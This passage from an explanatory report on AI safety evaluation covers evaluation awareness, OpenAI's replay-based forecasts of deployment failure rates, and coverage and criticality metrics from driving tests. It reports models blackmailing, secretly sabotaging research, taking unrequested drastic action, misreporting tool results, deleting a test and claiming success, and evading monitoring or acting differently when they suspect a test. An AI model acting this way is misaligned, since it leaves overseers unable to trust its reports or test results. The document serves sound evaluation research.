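| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | fell |

The refined audits were more realistic, but they also contained different temptations, so the results don't establish that GPT-5.5 behaves worse when it suspects a test and the other three behave better. The refined audits were longer and more gradual, and their harmful requests were less blatant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more likely to go along with harm when it was part of routine work. Much of GPT-5.5's worrying behaviour in the standard audits was drastic action that nobody had requested, such as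 emailing a regulator when it had found wrongdoing, been told to stand down and had no human to turn to. The refined audits did not create that situation. GPT-5.5 also voiced little suspicion in the standard audits, so its rate of voiced suspicion could not fall much.

Google DeepMind researchers tested Gemini in three sets of scenarios in which it could falsify data, cheat at a guessing game or blackmail an executive. They used a judge model to check Gemini's reasoning for clear signs that it considered the situation artificial. In runs with such signs, Gemini behaved unethically almost as often as it did overall.

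That average combines two opposite tendencies. Gemini behaved unethically less often when it thought the scenario was a trap or a safety test, and more often when it thought it was a puzzle or a piece of fiction. In the blackmail scenario, for example, it sometimes reasoned that the CEO's absence and the tight deadline were parts of a puzzle, and that blackmail was the solution. The researchers note that this pattern is only a correlation, and that in some runs Gemini recognised an ethics test and manipulated the data anyway.

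*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern, but with very few runs. The study gave 12 models a chance to interfere with an AI company's research. Of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro most often said it suspected it was being tested, in 12 of its 20 runs, and it also secretly sabotaged the work most often. It sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference that could easily be chance.

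*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* suggests that models may also behave badly in tests because they are acting out what researchers seem to want to see. When the researchers trained models to be more sycophantic, the models became more sensitive to signs of a test. However, the study's methods for examining and altering a model's internals could not distinguish this performance from real scheming.

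The direction of the effect therefore seems to depend on the model and on the purpose it infers for the test, so a developer can't correct for test awareness by adding a fixed margin to every result.

### False alarms and missed failures

If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, testing will miss some failures, and measures of awareness give only a rough idea of how many. In its scheming tests, GPT-5.2 voiced suspicion in about 27% of conversations but could recognise nearly 100% as tests when asked, so the share in which it was suspicious could be anywhere between those figures. If it misbehaved at the rates in the first example (10% when unsuspecting and 2% when suspicious), the tests could show a rate anywhere from 2% to about 8%, while the rate in deployment would be close to 10%.

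If a model treats a test as a game, its failures may be false alarms. Google DeepMind argues that alignment tests often can't establish even an upper or a lower limit on misbehaviour in deployment, because they can either overstate or understate it. Its researchers don't dismiss such failures altogether, since a model that switches into puzzle-solving might do the same in a real situation that resembles a puzzle.

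Making a test more realistic can also cause it to miss failures. After the changes in Petri 2.0, several models took less drastic action on their own initiative. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found that some models had probably overlooked the opportunity to misbehave because it now came later and among more mundane material. A lower score on a more realistic test may therefore mean only that the model didn't notice the opportunity.

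Evaluation awareness is probably less of a problem for tests of openly harmful requests. A real attacker's message can look just like a tester's, so a model that refuses because it suspects a test will probably refuse the attacker too. Evaluation awareness is more of a problem for tests of indirect prompt injection. If an agent becomes cautious because its simulated inbox looks fake, it may be less cautious in a real inbox that contains the same malicious email.

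### The Volkswagen emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known example of a product that detected when it was being tested. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation accusing the company of equipping about 482,000 of them with software that detected official emissions tests. According to the notice, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It ran the emissions controls fully during a test but made them less effective on the road, where the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

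This is nearly the worst case in the equation above, because the software reliably recognised official tests and changed the cars' behaviour a great deal. The change always made the cars look cleaner than they were.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, so investigators could look for the code and the people responsible. A language model can develop evaluation awareness without anyone programming it. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) traces how this happened in o3, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. During a stage of training meant only to improve o3's abilities, with no alignment exercises, the share of alignment tests in which it voiced suspicion that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. In many of those tests, its rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed about the same.

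*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model's behaviour can depend on signs of a test. The dependence can be incidental, as when a model has learned habits from exam-style questions that don't carry over to ordinary requests. It can also be strategic, meaning that the model uses the signs to pursue different aims in different settings, as Volkswagen's software was designed to do.

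Some of o3's behaviour looks more than incidental. In one test, researchers told the model that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. The model reasoned more about being evaluated as training progressed in this version, but not in one where a low score would block deployment. The released o3 took misaligned actions in 10.8% of samples on the original version of the test, up from 1.7% at the end of the earlier training stage.

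A learned tendency is also harder to remove than code. In a test of whether o3 would falsify records, later training reduced metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to act well for the right reasons or not to write down its thoughts about being graded. Training a model directly against such thoughts could make it better at hiding them.

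The problem may also be growing. Anthropic wrote in its safety report on Claude Sonnet 5 that voiced awareness of being tested was significantly higher than in earlier models.

Researchers at West Virginia University first found Volkswagen's excess emissions by driving its cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. They didn't need to see the software or know why the cars behaved differently in tests. A developer can similarly compare a model's failure rate in tests with its rate in real use, without knowing whether any difference comes from a deliberate strategy or an accident of training.

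## Replaying real conversations to forecast failure rates

A developer normally learns a model's real failure rate only after releasing it. In June 2026, OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a method for estimating that rate before release. OpenAI takes conversations that people had with an earlier model, has the unreleased model write the next reply, and counts the failures. These replays look much more like real use to the model than ordinary tests do.

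Unlike an attack test, a replay reflects both how often users make harmful requests and how often the model complies, because harmful requests appear in the sample about as often as in real use. If one message in 1,000 asks for something forbidden and the model complies with 2% of those requests, a large enough replay will show about 2 failures per 100,000 replies, without separate estimates of either rate.

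### The five steps

Williams and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each behaviour, and have a model grade the replies. The share it flags is the forecast.
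5. After release, grade real conversations with the same instructions and compare the rates.

The simulation stops after one reply, so it doesn't need a simulated user, but it also can't show how people would react to the new model. Any earlier replies in the conversation still come from the old model. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The study tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven involved harmful or forbidden content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task without doing it. The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

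The same grader scores the replies before and after release, so the comparison tests the replay but not the grader. If the grader missed half of all failures in both settings, a forecast could match the measured rate exactly while the true rate was twice as high.

### Measuring the error

The error of a forecast is the larger rate divided by the smaller:

error = max(forecast ÷ actual, actual ÷ forecast)

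If a behaviour occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 each have an error of 1.5. A perfect forecast has an error of 1.

Measuring forecast error as a ratio makes sense here because some behaviours are over 100 times more common than others. GPT-5.4 stated fabricated facts 322 times per 100,000 replies and gave unsafe answers about self-harm 3.7 times. Overestimating by 5 per 100,000 would barely change the first rate but would more than double the second.

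A ratio doesn't work if one of the rates is zero, so Williams and colleagues calculate every rate as (K + ½) / (N + 1), where K is the number of failures and N is the number of replies. No failures in 100,000 replies then gives a rate of about 0.5 per 100,000.

OpenAI gives the median error across its forecasts as 1.5, and says that the largest errors can be roughly ten times bigger.

### How good the forecasts were

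Williams and colleagues compared the replay with two simpler methods. One uses the previous model's failure rate as the forecast for the new model. The other uses "challenging prompts", real prompts that OpenAI selected because they had made earlier models misbehave.

The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error of the forecast | Error of assuming no change |
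|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The replay was most accurate for misreported tool results (first row), which became three times as common, almost exactly as predicted. Its worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The replay predicted that this would become about six times rarer, but it became three times as common.

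A simpler test is to predict whether each behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues could compare the replay with challenging prompts in 27 cases, covering nine kinds of forbidden content over three releases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replay predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of these, and the challenging prompts in 7.

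Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties. None of the models gave a bad answer to the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change at each release, but the real rate changed by a factor of 2.5 to 18. In the 14 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, the replay was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than guessing.

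The 12 out of 13 figure overstates how much developers can rely on a forecast, because they can't know before release which rates will change. They do know when the replay predicts a large change. Based on the paper's rounded rates, the replay predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10 of them.

Across 60 forecasts, covering all 20 behaviours and three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This high correlation partly reflects that some behaviours are always common and others always rare, so almost any sensible forecast would correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates, and the median error is about 1.5 for both.

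### The replay against an assumption of no change

Williams and colleagues preregistered a statistical test of whether the replay would beat each of the simpler methods on GPT-5.4. They filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. They then found two mistakes in the figures for the simpler methods, both of which had favoured the replay.

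In the table, p is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the replay had no real advantage.

| Forecasts | Behaviours where the replay beat "no change" | Behaviours where it beat challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing the real rates | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
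| Final, with the mistakes corrected | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

None of the three versions shows that the replay forecasts better than assuming no change. OpenAI's forecasts from before the release did not clearly beat the challenging prompts either. The final version narrowly beat them, but Williams and colleagues say this result isn't confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

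The test gives more weight to common behaviours, so a few of them largely decide the result. Fabricated facts and calculator hacking counted heavily against the replay, and misreported tool results heavily in its favour.

For the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay was more accurate than assuming no change on 8, but assuming no change is bound to do badly in those cases. For the 9 behaviours whose rates changed less, the replay was more accurate on only 3. It seems to add errors of its own, which matter most when rates have changed little. A developer could reasonably use the replay as a warning that a rate is about to change, and rely on the old model's rates for everything else.

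### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay environment differs from the real product, or because people's conversations change between one model and the next. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after its release. This gives three rates for each behaviour: GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations (the forecast), GPT-5.4 replayed on its own conversations, and GPT-5.4 in real use. The error then splits into two factors:

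forecast ÷ actual = (replay on old conversations ÷ replay on own conversations) × (replay on own conversations ÷ actual)

The first factor measures the effect of the change in conversations, because both of its rates use the same model and replay environment. The second measures the effect of the environment, because both of its rates use the same model and source of conversations. If the change in conversations doubled the forecast and the environment halved it, the two effects would cancel and the forecast would be right by luck.

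Most of the error in the worst forecasts came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT, a problem they say they have since fixed. If they are right, later forecasts should have fewer huge errors, but the GPT-5.4 results can't confirm that.

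Changes in conversations may be harder to deal with. Failure rates drift from week to week even while the same model is in service. For the median behaviour, this drift was larger than the difference between one model and the next, although OpenAI also changed the system prompt and other settings during those weeks. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period, and now think that using only the most recent ones might work better.

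### Finding failures nobody was tracking

The audit in the third step is meant to catch new kinds of failure. So far it has caught only one, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before OpenAI was using the full method. Williams and colleagues later ran the audit on a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment and found the behaviour, so running it before the release would have revealed the problem. They found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations. Finding one fairly common behaviour in hindsight is weak evidence of how many subtler ones the audit would miss.

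This success and the 21-fold error concern the same behaviour, so a replay can reveal that a failure exists and still give a very inaccurate estimate of how often it happens.

### Replaying agents without real tools

Agents are harder to replay because their behaviour depends on things outside the conversation. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and the files and websites it used may have changed since.

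Since real tool access could also be dangerous, OpenAI had GPT-5.4 make up the tool results. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the tool simulator four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that it could return the real result if the new model made the same tool call
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
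- a searchable collection of tool calls and results from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

The simulator can also use the original session to reproduce temporary faults, such as a service outage. This can affect the forecast because agents often misbehave when a tool fails unexpectedly.

A judge model then compared real and simulated endings to the same sessions. Without the extra help, the simulated endings had a realism win rate of 11.6%. With all four kinds of help, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what it would be if the judge were guessing. The synthetic coding audits in the previous section stayed below 50%, but those audits simulated much more of the session.

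The judge was also based on GPT-5.4, so it may have had the same blind spots as the simulator. Comparing the simulated and real rates of misbehaviour is a better check. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates roughly matched. But this is probably the easiest case, because a model replaying its own session will often make the same tool calls as before, which lets the simulator copy many of the real results. A new model that approaches the task differently will get more invented results.

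OpenAI has since replayed more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may be better behaved. However, OpenAI also reports that Astra's reasoning tends to be shorter and less informative, so the graders may have missed more of its misbehaviour if they relied on reasoning, as graders did to detect dishonesty in the GPT-5.4 study.

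### Using public conversations instead

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations. To test whether outsiders could forecast failure rates without them, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

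Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. About 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. They are far too imprecise for a pass-or-fail limit, but they separate common failures from rare ones. Replaying WildChat conversations also produced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, even though the original conversations came from models that didn't do this.

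The forecasts were much worse for six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as misreporting tool results. On average, the errors for these were about 37 times larger than for the other behaviours, although a few very large errors can dominate an average like this. WildChat contains little that resembles an agent's work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

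Outsiders also can't usually see a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0. The forecasts for concealed uncertainty worsened most, with errors about three times larger, since it is hard to tell that a model is hiding its doubts without seeing them.

Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of these models also had published Petri scores. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order, although Petri uses invented, high-stakes scenarios and WildChat is mostly ordinary chat.

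This agreement could mean that everyday behaviour predicts behaviour in extreme situations. Sheahan and Carroll suggest a more cautious explanation: ordinary faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, also drive much of the Petri score. In that case, a good overall Petri score is weaker evidence about rare, dangerous behaviour than its scenarios suggest. No one has yet compared either method's ranking of the four companies' models with failure rates across all of their products.

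### Has anyone else done this?

No other developer appears to have published forecasts like these and then checked their accuracy after release. Anthropic's searches of simulated deployments produced only rough estimates. The evidence that replay can forecast failure rates therefore comes from one company, which built the method, chose the graders and holds the data.

Some outside researchers have measured real use directly. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions for the research group Transluce. Agents seriously overstated their success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. In one session, an agent deleted a test it couldn't convert, then reported that it had converted the set.

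These figures describe what agents had already done, so they don't test a forecast. They also aren't comparable with OpenAI's figures, because a session can contain many replies. Some of the sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset that might serve the same purpose for coding agents as WildChat does for chatbots. A company with private data would first have to check how well SWE-chat predicts real rates.

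### What replay can and can't replace

The GPT-5 results show that a model's score on deliberately hard prompts poorly predicts how often it will fail in everyday use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, bad answers to the hard prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in everyday use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. For non-violent crime, GPT-5.4 gave no bad answers to the hard prompts. Williams and colleagues estimated from this that the everyday rate would be 0.7 per 100,000, but it was 11.4.

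Part of the problem is that Williams and colleagues converted test scores into real-world rates using a line fitted to the results of just three earlier models. The choice of prompts also matters, because they are cases that earlier models got wrong, and a new model may fail on different ones.

Hard prompts can also cause false alarms. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% for safe answers to hate prompts, down from 94.3% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI investigated and found that the supposed failures were translations of hateful text, which its rules allow.

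Hard prompts show whether a model can still fail in situations where earlier models did, which a developer needs to know even if those situations are uncommon. OpenAI never meant these prompts to measure everyday failure rates, and it warns in its safety report on GPT-5.2-Codex that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes hard prompts, jailbreak tests and a replay of internal Codex use.

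Replay can't replace an attack test, because it mostly misses rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the rates for the oversampling. OpenAI has since described LASER, a method that it says uses classifiers and reasoning models to pick the conversations most worth evaluating. Even with these methods, a failure can appear in the replay only if some past conversation could trigger it.

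Replay also overestimates how well a model resists attackers. If an old conversation contains a jailbreak, replaying it tests only whether the attack transfers from the previous model, not whether an attacker could adapt it to the new one. The sample may also miss serious attackers, because it excludes temporary chats, API traffic and users who have opted out of sharing data.

The most basic problem is that old conversations don't include any use of new features. Suppose a company lets its chatbot read users' email for the first time. None of the old conversations contains an email with hidden instructions, so replaying them would forecast no failures from such emails, even if the new chatbot would readily follow the instructions.

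## How driving tests choose scenarios: coverage and criticality

Recorded driving, like a replayed conversation, contains only situations that have already happened, so engineers who test automated vehicles also create new ones in simulation. They can create far more than they could ever run, so they use coverage and criticality to choose among them. Coverage is how much of a defined space of situations the tests have exercised. Criticality is how close a run came to harm, which lets engineers learn from runs without a crash.

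### From a description to a single run

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) describes scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a car follows a truck in the right-hand lane of a motorway, in a curve". It is useful for discussion, but a simulator can't run it. A logical scenario replaces the words with ranges for quantities such as lane width, curve radius and the position of each vehicle. It can also include how often each value occurs on real roads, and conditions such as the truck being ahead of the car. A concrete scenario takes one value from each range, and an engineer turns it into a test by adding what the car should do.

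*SceML* (2021), which describes a modelling tool for driving scenarios, gives an example with numbers.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Functional | The car turns right at an intersection while a bike crosses the street |
| Logical | Lane width 2.5–3.5 m, car speed 1.0–2.0 m/s, bike speed 0.8–1.2 m/s |
| Concrete | Lane width 3.0 m, car speed 1.3 m/s, bike speed 1.0 m/s |

In steps of 0.1, these ranges contain 11 × 11 × 5 = 605 concrete scenarios. Halving the steps gives 3,969, and each extra quantity multiplies the total. An evenly spaced grid can also miss the worst cases. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) cites earlier research in which a grid missed scenarios more critical than those it included.

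The operational design domain limits which quantities and ranges matter. It lists the conditions in which the system is designed to work, such as road type, weather, time of day and traffic. A system for motorways needs scenarios with rain and curves, while one that parks cars in a garage may not need weather. A proposed United Nations framework requires test scenarios to cover this domain adequately (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024, *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*), so developers need a way to measure coverage.

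Petri's seed instructions resemble functional scenarios. The auditor turns each one into a concrete conversation without first listing quantities and their ranges. Testers can count the instructions they have used but can't work out what share of the possible conversations they have tried.

### Four kinds of coverage

De Gelder and colleagues want a coverage measure to be a percentage that testers can bring to 100% in practice. The number of kilometres driven doesn't qualify because it has no upper limit, and the number of failures found doesn't qualify because nobody knows how many exist.

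Parameter-range coverage is the share of listed values that at least one run has used. In *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025) varied five quantities in encounters with pedestrians and cyclists: the car's speed (7 values), the pedestrian's or cyclist's speed (5), the angle of approach (8), the starting distance (9) and the moment of appearance (6). They reached 100% coverage with more than 1,000 runs.

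Nine runs could have earned the same score, because each run uses one value of every quantity and the longest list has nine values. The lists allow 15,120 combinations, so 1,000 different runs would try less than 7% of them. Chandra Shekar and Arab also report a more useful figure: they tested 87% of the combinations they had identified as high-risk.

Combinatorial coverage measures how many combinations of values the tests include. In its most common form, every pair of values from different quantities must appear together in at least one run. The US standards institute NIST studied software failures between 1999 and 2004 and found that most depended on one or two conditions, with progressively fewer depending on three or more. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* gives the example of a fault that appears only when altitude is 0 and volume is below 2.2, which testing every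 pair would expose. NIST warns that testing pairs is not enough, and suggests covering every combination of four to six values for strong assurance.

Driving researchers have adopted the method. According to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), a tool called ComOpT used it to find many failures in Apollo, a driving system. Random testing might have found many of the same failures, so this result doesn't show that the method works better than random testing.

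In *Situation coverage*, Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) argue that testers should base tests on the outside world instead of the machine's design. If a robot's software distinguishes dry, wet and icy weather, tests based on the software will cover those three and miss snow. In one of their imagined cases, a delivery robot leaves an icy road to avoid a pile-up, handles the snow-covered verge as if it were grass, and slides towards a crowd of children. Situation coverage is the proportion of external situations on a list that the tests have included.

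Another of their cases involves an ice-cream van with an object on its roof that looks like a missile. Few testers would think of this, and a list includes only what its writers think of. Every list also assumes that the machine behaves the same way in all situations that the list treats as one, which Alexander and colleagues call a uniformity hypothesis. If a car brakes for pedestrians in dark coats but not in yellow ones, a list with a single entry for "pedestrian" will hide the fault.

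In *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, Proma and Alexander (2023) planted faults in a simulated car and sent it through a junction in varied conditions. Tests chosen for situation coverage detected the faults no better than random ones. The study tried only one version of the method at one junction, but it is a reason not to assume that tests with higher coverage find more faults.

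Requirement coverage starts from the rules the car must obey. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *STADA*, split each rule into a precondition and a required behaviour. For example, a car that starts behind a bike and later gets in front of it must keep a safe distance while passing. A run in which the car never overtakes the bike can't test that rule. Their program works out the different ways a precondition can arise and builds simulations for them. On the most detailed of three coverage measures, it covered more than twice as much as the best alternative, and it needed only a sixth as many simulations to match that alternative's coverage. These results measure coverage rather than faults found, and requirement coverage can't reveal dangers that the rules leave out.

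This method should also work well for AI agents with explicit rules. For the insulin-selling agent in the 2025 competition, the precondition is that a customer wants insulin, and the required behaviour is charging at most $35 a vial. A tester can list the ways a customer might ask for insulin and check the price automatically.

Real data can show whether a list of scenarios is complete. De Gelder and colleagues checked ten categories of scenario, such as a vehicle cutting in, against drone recordings of about 110,000 vehicles on German motorways. Each of their 18 labels for details such as the positions of nearby vehicles occurred at least ten times in every category, so coverage by that measure was 100%. But about a quarter of the recorded moments didn't fit any category, often because no other vehicle was doing anything on the list. With an added category for having no vehicle ahead, every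 moment would fit at least one.

A chatbot developer could run the same check by counting how many real conversations fit none of its test categories. A very broad category would raise the score, as it did for the motorway data, without making the tests more thorough. Menzel and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the methods for choosing values had no way to determine meaningful coverage, and *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still describes this as an open challenge.

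Choosing scenarios isn't always better than ordinary driving. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) compares the two mathematically. Suppose engineers divide their tests equally among ten kinds of condition, and the car fails in only one of them. If that condition makes up 1% of ordinary driving, it gets ten times as many tests as it would on the road. If it makes up 40%, it gets a quarter as many, so ordinary driving would find the failures sooner.

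### Pair coverage for conversations

Suppose a developer describes each test conversation by five factors.

| Factor | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| User | Customer, teenager, professional, deliberate attacker | 4 |
| Subject | Health, money, weapons, hacking, elections | 5 |
| Where the request appears | Chat message, uploaded file, web page | 3 |
| Language | English, Spanish, Hindi, Swahili | 4 |
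| Length | One, five or twenty turns | 3 |

There are 4 × 5 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 720 combinations. Full parameter-range coverage takes five conversations, one for each subject. Pair coverage takes at least 20, because there are 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of subject and user, and each conversation contains one of them. If carefully arranged, 20 conversations also contain all the remaining pairs.

That greatly reduces the number of tests, but it leaves 700 combinations untried. The five factors allow 533 different sets of three values. Each conversation contains ten such sets, so 20 conversations can include at most 200 and must miss at least 333, or 62%. Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous hacking advice only in Swahili, and only when the request is on a web page. The tests include at most 20 of the 60 combinations of subject, language and place, so they will probably miss this one. Covering every set of three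 values would take at least 80 conversations.

The tests can also miss a failure in a pair they cover, because a language model's replies vary. If the chatbot fails 10% of the time with a certain pair, a single conversation has a 90% chance of missing the failure. The developer would need 29 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and repeating all 20 tests that often would take 580 conversations. The factors also leave out the exact wording of the messages and the order of events, which many attacks depend on.

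In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how well pair coverage works on models that answer questions about pictures. They degraded the pictures, for instance by blurring them, and added noise such as typing errors to the questions. They ran all 400 combinations of picture and text changes for each question, so they could check what any smaller set of tests would have missed.

The two Qwen models answered some questions correctly under every change to the picture alone and every change to the text alone, but got 26–29% of these wrong under at least one combination of picture and text changes. Trying 25 combinations chosen for pair coverage exposed 53–57% of these vulnerable questions. Trying the most severe combinations first exposed 65–68%, and an order learned from other models' failures exposed about 80%.

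So knowing where other models had failed was more useful than spreading the tests evenly. This fits the evidence that models share weaknesses, although Wan and Wang tested accidental damage to the input, not deliberate attacks. A developer with records of past failures should probably use some of its tests on those failures and use pair coverage to look for failures elsewhere.

### Measuring how close a run came to a crash

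Coverage doesn't depend on what happened in a run. For that, engineers use criticality metrics, some of which traffic researchers developed in the 1970s to study human drivers. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, review dozens of them. Time to collision is the best known. When one vehicle follows another and both hold their speed:

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

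A gap of 30 m that closes at 15 m/s gives 2 seconds. Required deceleration measures how hard the car behind must brake to avoid a crash if the vehicle ahead keeps its speed:

required deceleration = closing speed² ÷ (2 × gap)

In the same example, the required braking is 225 ÷ 60, or 3.75 m/s². A gap of 10 m that closes at 5 m/s also gives a time to collision of 2 seconds, but requires only a third as much braking, 1.25 m/s².

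Time to collision works poorly at junctions. Two vehicles may cross the same spot a moment apart, and if the calculation predicts that they will never be there together, the time to collision is infinite. Post-encroachment time is more useful here:

post-encroachment time = moment the later road user enters the shared area − moment the earlier one leaves it

If a cyclist clears the crossing point 4.0 seconds into a run and a car reaches it at 5.2 seconds, the gap is 1.2 seconds. Engineers can calculate this gap only afterwards, so it can't serve as a warning during the run.

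Time to collision can miss danger even on a straight road. If a car is 2 m behind a truck at motorway speed and both go equally fast, the time to collision is infinite. Westhofen and colleagues therefore recommend using several metrics together and checking each for sensitivity (the share of critical situations it flags) and specificity (the share of uncritical ones it leaves unflagged). For example, a metric that flags 80 of 100 critical runs and 90 of 900 uncritical ones has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, yet fewer than half of the 170 flagged runs are critical.

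### Searching for dangerous runs

A criticality metric shows how close a safe run came to a crash, which helps a program choose what to test next. If the program records only whether each run crashed, safe runs give it no such guidance. With the metric, the program runs a scenario, records the lowest time to collision, changes something such as the moment a pedestrian steps out, and keeps the change if the time falls. After many rounds, it may reach a crash that random tests would almost never produce. *Risk-Aware Driving Scenario Analysis with Large Language Models* (Gao, Piccinini and Betz, 2025) uses a language model for part of this work. The model identifies which road users pose a risk, and the system then changes their positions and paths to make a harmless scenario critical.

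However, a search keeps any change that improves the score, whether or not it could happen on a road. It might place a pedestrian 5 m in front of a car travelling at 15 m/s. Avoiding that collision would take 22.5 m/s² of braking, more than twice the acceleration of gravity, which no ordinary car can manage. The run looks extremely critical, but we learn nothing about the driving software from it, because any car would have crashed. *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (Gao, Piccinini and colleagues, 2025) lists unrealistic cases among the common faults of traditional scenario generation methods.

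Engineers can discard crashes that nobody could have avoided, or draw values from the distributions seen in real traffic, a method that *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes. The coverage score in *WM-Cov* (2026) tracks, among other things, whether each run is valid enough to count as evidence. But a search that stays close to recorded traffic is less likely to find unrecorded dangers.

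Implausible inputs matter more in tests of language models than in driving tests, because an attacker can choose them. A pedestrian doesn't study a car's software to find a step that will make it fail, but an attacker may well send gibberish that no ordinary user would type. A developer can treat that gibberish as a false alarm when estimating accidental failures, but not when testing resistance to attack.

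### Whether near misses predict crashes

*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out that counting near misses doesn't by itself show how likely a crash is. To estimate that likelihood from near misses, researchers use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for events rarer than any in the data. They fit a curve to the most severe near misses and extend it to the point where the time to collision reaches zero.

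Suppose researchers count every time to collision below 1.5 seconds as a conflict. The estimated probability that a conflict is a crash is then:

(1 + ξ × 1.5 ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

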